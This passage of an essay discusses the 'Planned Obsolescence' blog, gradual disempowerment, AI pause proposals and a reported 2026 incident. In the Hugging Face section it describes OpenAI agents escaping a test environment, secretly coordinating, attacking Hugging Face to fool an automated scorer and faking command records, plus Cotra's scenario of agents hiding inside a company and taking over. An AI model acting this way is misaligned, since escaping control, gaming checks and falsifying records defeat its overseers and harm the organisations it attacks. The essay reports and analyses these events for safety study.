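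Another reason is that companies can change the rules. In a passage that Mowshowitz discusses in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, *Gradual Disempowerment* considers using state power and culture to protect people's economic position. It warns that companies that profit from replacing people would use their growing wealth to influence both. Mowshowitz adds that stopping the use of AI is much harder than pausing its development, since every firm, person and country has something to gain by using it. The argument is persuasive for rules that protect particular jobs, because those rules cost employers and customers money every day, but less so for voting and property. Companies rely on property law themselves, and voters can resist the lobbying as long as elections are fair.

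Owners may also stop understanding what they own. A shareholder who cannot follow a company's decisions has to rely on an AI's account of them, and might approve anything. Shareholders already depend on managers and accountants in much the same way, though, and an aligned AI could explain the decisions more clearly than either and warn owners if they were losing control. This reply depends on the AI being aligned, because a shareholder who votes as a misaligned AI advises has given it control of the company.

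None of these reasons shows that people must lose control once their work is worthless. People who start with votes, property and independent courts have a fair chance of keeping them. The argument is much stronger for people who own little and whose government already ignores them, because their work may be their only leverage.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 an AI system acted against its developer's intentions on a large scale, well before anyone could run an AI company without people. According to Reuters' *OpenAI models 'go rogue'* (2026), OpenAI was testing some of its most advanced models in a controlled environment when they escaped, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Cotra and two co-authors wrote up an independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, according to Dwarkesh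 Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*.

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had worked out a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

In a post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra listed five things she had been very wrong about before the investigation. She had imagined a few separate escapes, with only occasional contact between agents. She had also assumed the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test. They had already found a general way to get the answers, but they expected an automated scorer to check how they had done it. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information to help them fool the scorer.

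Another surprise was that some agents ended their own runs early to help the rest, which Platformer also highlighted in its report on her post. The last was that about 7% of the transcripts the investigators studied contained faked records, in which an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another.

The OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face attack were rogue in the sense used here, because they acted against OpenAI's intentions and outside its control. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, rejected the word soon after the attack became public. He told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, that the agent had done what it was asked to do and had cheated to manage it. He was right that the agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing suggests that they wanted power for its own sake. But the investigation, published a month later, also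 found that many agents helped others when it did nothing for their own results, which is harder to explain as trying too hard to complete a task.

This bears on the weak step in Cotra's 2022 argument. Small-scale cheating grew into an ambitious joint project that outlasted the individual agents' runs, but it did not become an attempt to take control from people, so the largest part of that step remains untested.

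People were still indispensable to AI research that July, yet OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing. According to the timeline in 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, most of the agents stopped at once on 12 July, for unknown reasons, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI did not notice until 19 July, after agents in a separate test had found keys left behind by the first group and gained administrator access to one of its computing clusters. Human usefulness therefore does not guarantee human control. It may still have limited the harm, because the agents controlled no institutions. Hugging Face's staff could respond, and neither the company nor its customers suffered major damage.

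Cotra wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". This figure is an impression, and there is no agreed scale to check it against. She later explained how a takeover could happen. She expected that within about six months the best agents would probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. They could recruit newer models and weaken the company's security. As the company delegated more of its work, they might come to control both its operations and the development of future AI. By then governments and armies might depend on the same systems, which would allow the agents to seize power by force.

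In this scenario, rogue agents appear first and then gain their power through the handover. They would also have to stay hidden from people for much longer than the July agents tried to. Cotra thinks the July agents could easily have hidden better if they had been trying to fool human investigators rather than a scorer. She told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the incident "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get".

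## Slowing down, and how others responded

By the time OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Piper had been arguing for more than three years that AI development should slow down. In March 2023 Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and many others signed an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Piper responded within days in *Is it time for a pause?*, a post on Planned Obsolescence. She sympathised with the letter but wanted a different kind of pause.

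### Stopping at the brink

Piper thinks the most important time to pause is when the next model would be powerful enough to make humans entirely obsolete. In her view, developers should then stop for as long as they need to work on alignment, with help from the models they already have.

The letter's pause would have started at once and could have ended after six months, whatever researchers had learned by then. Piper's pause had no fixed length, and its start depended on what the next model could do. She also wanted developers to slow down immediately, and to slow down more later. Ideally, they would have paused after GPT-4, made models slightly bigger, paused again to test them, and repeated the process. But she thought an early pause was mostly valuable as preparation for the harder job of recognising the brink and stopping there.

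Many developers expected to build world-changing AI within three to five years. Piper thought they were reasonably likely to be wrong, but suspected they would succeed given fifteen or twenty years. She was much more optimistic about humanity's chances with twenty years than with five, partly because models had become good enough for useful experiments on deception and manipulation.

She doubted that the letter would achieve much by itself. Pauses are hard to enforce, and she was more enthusiastic about requiring independent audits before companies train dangerous models. If the labs went straight back to work after six months, the public might conclude that the pause had been for show. OpenAI may also have been the only company that could train a model larger than GPT-4 in that time. Its rivals could use the six months to catch up, and OpenAI might then attempt an even larger training run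 than it had planned.

Piper's own pause would be difficult in practice because someone has to judge what a model will be able to do before anyone trains it. METR needed weeks of inside access just to estimate how much existing models had sped up Anthropic's research. A company about to overtake its rivals also has a strong reason to deny that it has reached the brink. So Piper's pause could hardly work without the audits she preferred to the letter's pause.

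### The price of waiting

Piper took up the main argument against delay in *The costs of caution*. A Twitter user, Josh Cason, had asked supporters of a moratorium to think of people with terminal illnesses who could not wait for it to end. Piper thought he deserved a full answer. About 150,000 people die every day, and she wrote that sufficiently advanced medicine could prevent nearly all of those deaths. Tens of thousands of leading biomedical researchers now work on preventing them. She argued that AI could add the equivalent of hundreds of millions more, all better than the best humans, and that a cure for cancer we might otherwise have found in 2200 could come within years. If it goes well, she wrote, AI that makes humans obsolete would more or less "bring the 24th century crashing down on the 21st".

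Her grandparents were in their nineties, and she thought faster AI might be their best chance of living more than a few more years. She still favoured delay. Her reasoning can be set out like this:

1. If advanced AI goes well, it will soon prevent many deaths, so delay costs lives.
2. If it goes badly, it could cause a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers.
3. More time to work on safety makes that catastrophe less likely.
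4. Humanity can still have the benefits after a delay, but not after the catastrophe.
5. Delay is therefore worth its cost if it reduces the risk by enough.

Piper did not say how much would be enough, but her figures allow a rough estimate. Suppose a delay costs *L* lives and lowers the probability of a catastrophe that kills everyone by *r*. Counting only the 8 billion or so people alive today, the delay saves more lives than it costs when

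*r* × 8 billion > *L*

At 150,000 deaths a day, a year's delay means at most 55 million deaths that AI could have prevented, so the delay has to lower the risk by about 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile. If AI would have prevented only half of those deaths, 0.35 points is enough. *L* also has to be discounted for the chance that AI goes wrong, because an AI that kills everyone wouldn't save those lives. Counting future generations would lower the threshold much further.

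Waiting twenty years instead of five is harder to justify. About 820 million people would die in the extra fifteen years, so the added delay would have to reduce the risk by more than 10 percentage points. Someone who puts the total risk at 5% could not accept that trade on these terms, but someone who puts it at 40% might easily accept it.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, several readers questioned the benefits. One pointed out that scientists designed a COVID vaccine very quickly, and that trials and manufacturing took most of the time. Another replied that AI arriving in 2035 could bring a cure for cancer forward from 2200 to 2040, even with years of trials. This reader added that 100 million tireless planners could also speed up manufacturing.

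Others thought society could get the medical benefits without the danger, because caution about large language models need not hold up narrower systems for biology or robotics. Someone answered that a model as good with viral genomes as GPT-4 was with language would itself threaten civilisation. The researcher Matthew Barnett later wrote on the forum that he expects AlphaFold, an AI system for biology, to do far less for human health than general-purpose agents that can replace workers in many jobs. He thinks those agents are dangerous for the same reason they are useful. Narrow tools could probably deliver some of the benefits during a delay, which would make *L* smaller, but they seem unlikely to deliver most of them.

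One commenter doubted that the benefits would reach the poor, since people already die of diseases that others can pay to cure. Piper expected AI to make medicine and other goods much cheaper. But if AI also made human labour worthless, many people would lose the wages they need to buy even cheap medicine. This is a serious objection to Piper's hopes for AI, but it hardly weakens her case for delay, because if AI would save fewer people, fewer would die because of a delay.

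### Barnett's case against delay

In 2023 Barnett argued on Twitter that a ban on large training runs could make AI progress more dangerous. Chips and algorithms would keep improving during the ban, so companies could make a sudden leap when it ended. Suppose a company normally triples its training compute every year. After a four-year ban, it could increase its compute 81-fold at once, without learning from the three intermediate models it would otherwise have trained. Barnett also thought a ban would shrink OpenAI's lead and tempt it to cut corners, whereas a company far ahead of its rivals has room to slow down when AI becomes dangerous.

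Governments could avoid the leap by relaxing the limit gradually, which is close to what Piper wanted. Barnett agreed this was possible in theory, but feared that a war, for example, might lead the United States to drop the limit overnight. His argument against the letter is strong, and Piper shared some of his worries about it. The argument is weaker against a pause just before a dangerous model is trained, when the alternative is to train it straight away.

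Barnett has since argued more broadly for speeding up AI, and his examples fit the inequality above. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one. The one-year delay could lead to 55 million deaths and save 800 million lives in expectation, while the ten-year delay could lead to 550 million deaths and save 80 million lives. So he and Piper could agree on the arithmetic and still disagree about *r*. Barnett thinks that AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and that delay would barely change the odds. He also gives little weight to future generations here, partly because AIs that replaced humanity would presumably build their own civilisation.

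He argues that planes, lifts and anaesthetics became safer because people used them widely and fixed what went wrong. But that works only if somebody survives the failure and notices it. Researchers learned a lot from the Hugging Face attack, though OpenAI was slow to notice it.

### Pacing the frontier in 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies have signed, asks for some of what Piper had wanted. It calls on the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The signatories wanted the means to slow down, because competition discourages any company or country from doing so alone, but they did not ask for a pause.

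Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress that September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that he too had a personal reason to want fast progress, because his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejected an outright pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

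He proposed a waiting period instead. After training a model significantly more capable than earlier ones, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially and, with enough political will, could presumably turn it into something like Piper's open-ended pause.

Anthropic will also try out a 14-day version of the wait by itself, and it has delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's explanation that the company needed time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei called six weeks very substantial given that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.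 Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

Anthropic's researchers can keep working during the six weeks without pretraining, and the delayed run can use whatever they discover. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thought this estimate was slightly too low.

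The waiting periods would do more. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long the waiting periods would delay superintelligence. A waiting period applies to each new model, so the total delay can exceed the length of one wait. But research continues during each wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse, and this limits the delay. The table applies Piper's daily death toll to these estimates, again assuming that AI would have prevented every death.

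| Measure | Estimated postponement | Lives lost, at most | Cut in risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | 2–3 days | 300,000–450,000 | about 0.005 points |
| 14-day wait | 37 days | 5.6 million | 0.07 points |
| 60-day wait | 126 days | 19 million | 0.24 points |

By this estimate, all three measures could easily be worthwhile. Better security for one model might cut the risk by 0.005 points even without delaying dangerous capabilities. But the measures have small downsides mainly because any delay would be short, and none would come close to adding the extra years that Piper wanted.

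This is also the main complaint of people who want to go further. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the 14-day wait to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months, wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

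David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, objects from the opposite direction. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to hold back smaller ones. He argued that big labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while the makers of many small custom models cannot. Piper had already warned in 2023 that rules that looked like an attack on commercial rivals would win less support.

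Sacks's argument is stronger against some parts of the plan than others. A $5 million audit would be trivial for Anthropic but could ruin a start-up. But the waiting period would apply only to models significantly more capable than existing ones, so it would mostly slow the leaders, including Anthropic. Much depends on how a law defines the frontier, and lawmakers will face pressure to define it broadly because safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and modify.

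Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on a system of approvals. Liability gives companies a reason to prevent harms that a court can later make them pay for. It does little to prevent a catastrophe that no court would survive, though Sacks would probably not accept that AI could cause one. He told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

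On the day Amodei published the sequel, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI should be allowed to surpass people. VandeHei and Allen quote their warning that humans might be unable to control even perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. Their warning is closer to the worry behind the blog's name than anything the 2023 letter requested. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were still no new laws.

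### Responses to the blog

None of this is evidence that Planned Obsolescence changed anyone's policy. The blog's reception was friendly at first. When Cotra announced it on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader called her and Piper among the very best communicators on alignment, and others mostly asked for a podcast feed and for more of the posts to appear on the forum. Readers there argued about the pause, the benefits of AI and the meaning of "aligned". The idea that competition would make human decisions irrelevant drew little published criticism in 2023, perhaps partly because the blog gave it much less space than alignment.

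Cotra's 2026 posts drew more argument, mostly about dates and evidence, as in her debate with Lee. Her post on the acceleration at Anthropic received 209 likes and 40 comments on Substack, and Häggström and other writers quoted it. Cotra thanked Lifland for comments on that post, so the AI Futures Project's similar views are not an entirely independent endorsement. 80,000 Hours has interviewed her at length, but mainly about forecasting and using AI for safety research.

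Others objected to the word "rogue". In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, which the technology site Techdirt files under Cotra's name, Moody (2026) argues that the word treats software as if it were a person and obscures the real issues. The objection concerns how people describe incidents like the Hugging Face attack, and the case for human obsolescence does not depend on the word.

The most prominent recent book on the same theme is *Obsolete*, by the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026). It describes a trillion-dollar race to replace people and sets out a plan for deciding AI's future democratically. Lovely spoke to Cotra, among hundreds of other people, while working on the book, but there is no clear evidence that the blog influenced it, and the word "obsolete" is too common to show that it did.

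Lovely also focuses more on who is driving the race and how the public could stop them than on the competition argument, in which even reluctant managers have to hand over decisions. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?*, a review of the book, presents obsolescence as a problem of political economy, in which a tiny group with enormous resources is trying to replace everyone else. Lovely takes encouragement from the Nuclear Freeze movement, which the book credits with turning Ronald Reagan towards arms control.

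The reviewer for Jacobin has a friend, a software engineer, whose colleagues now ask why he doesn't just give the problem to Claude whenever a hard one comes up. He still has his job and doesn't mind that Claude finds the answers, but it bothers him that his colleagues no longer treat him as an authority.
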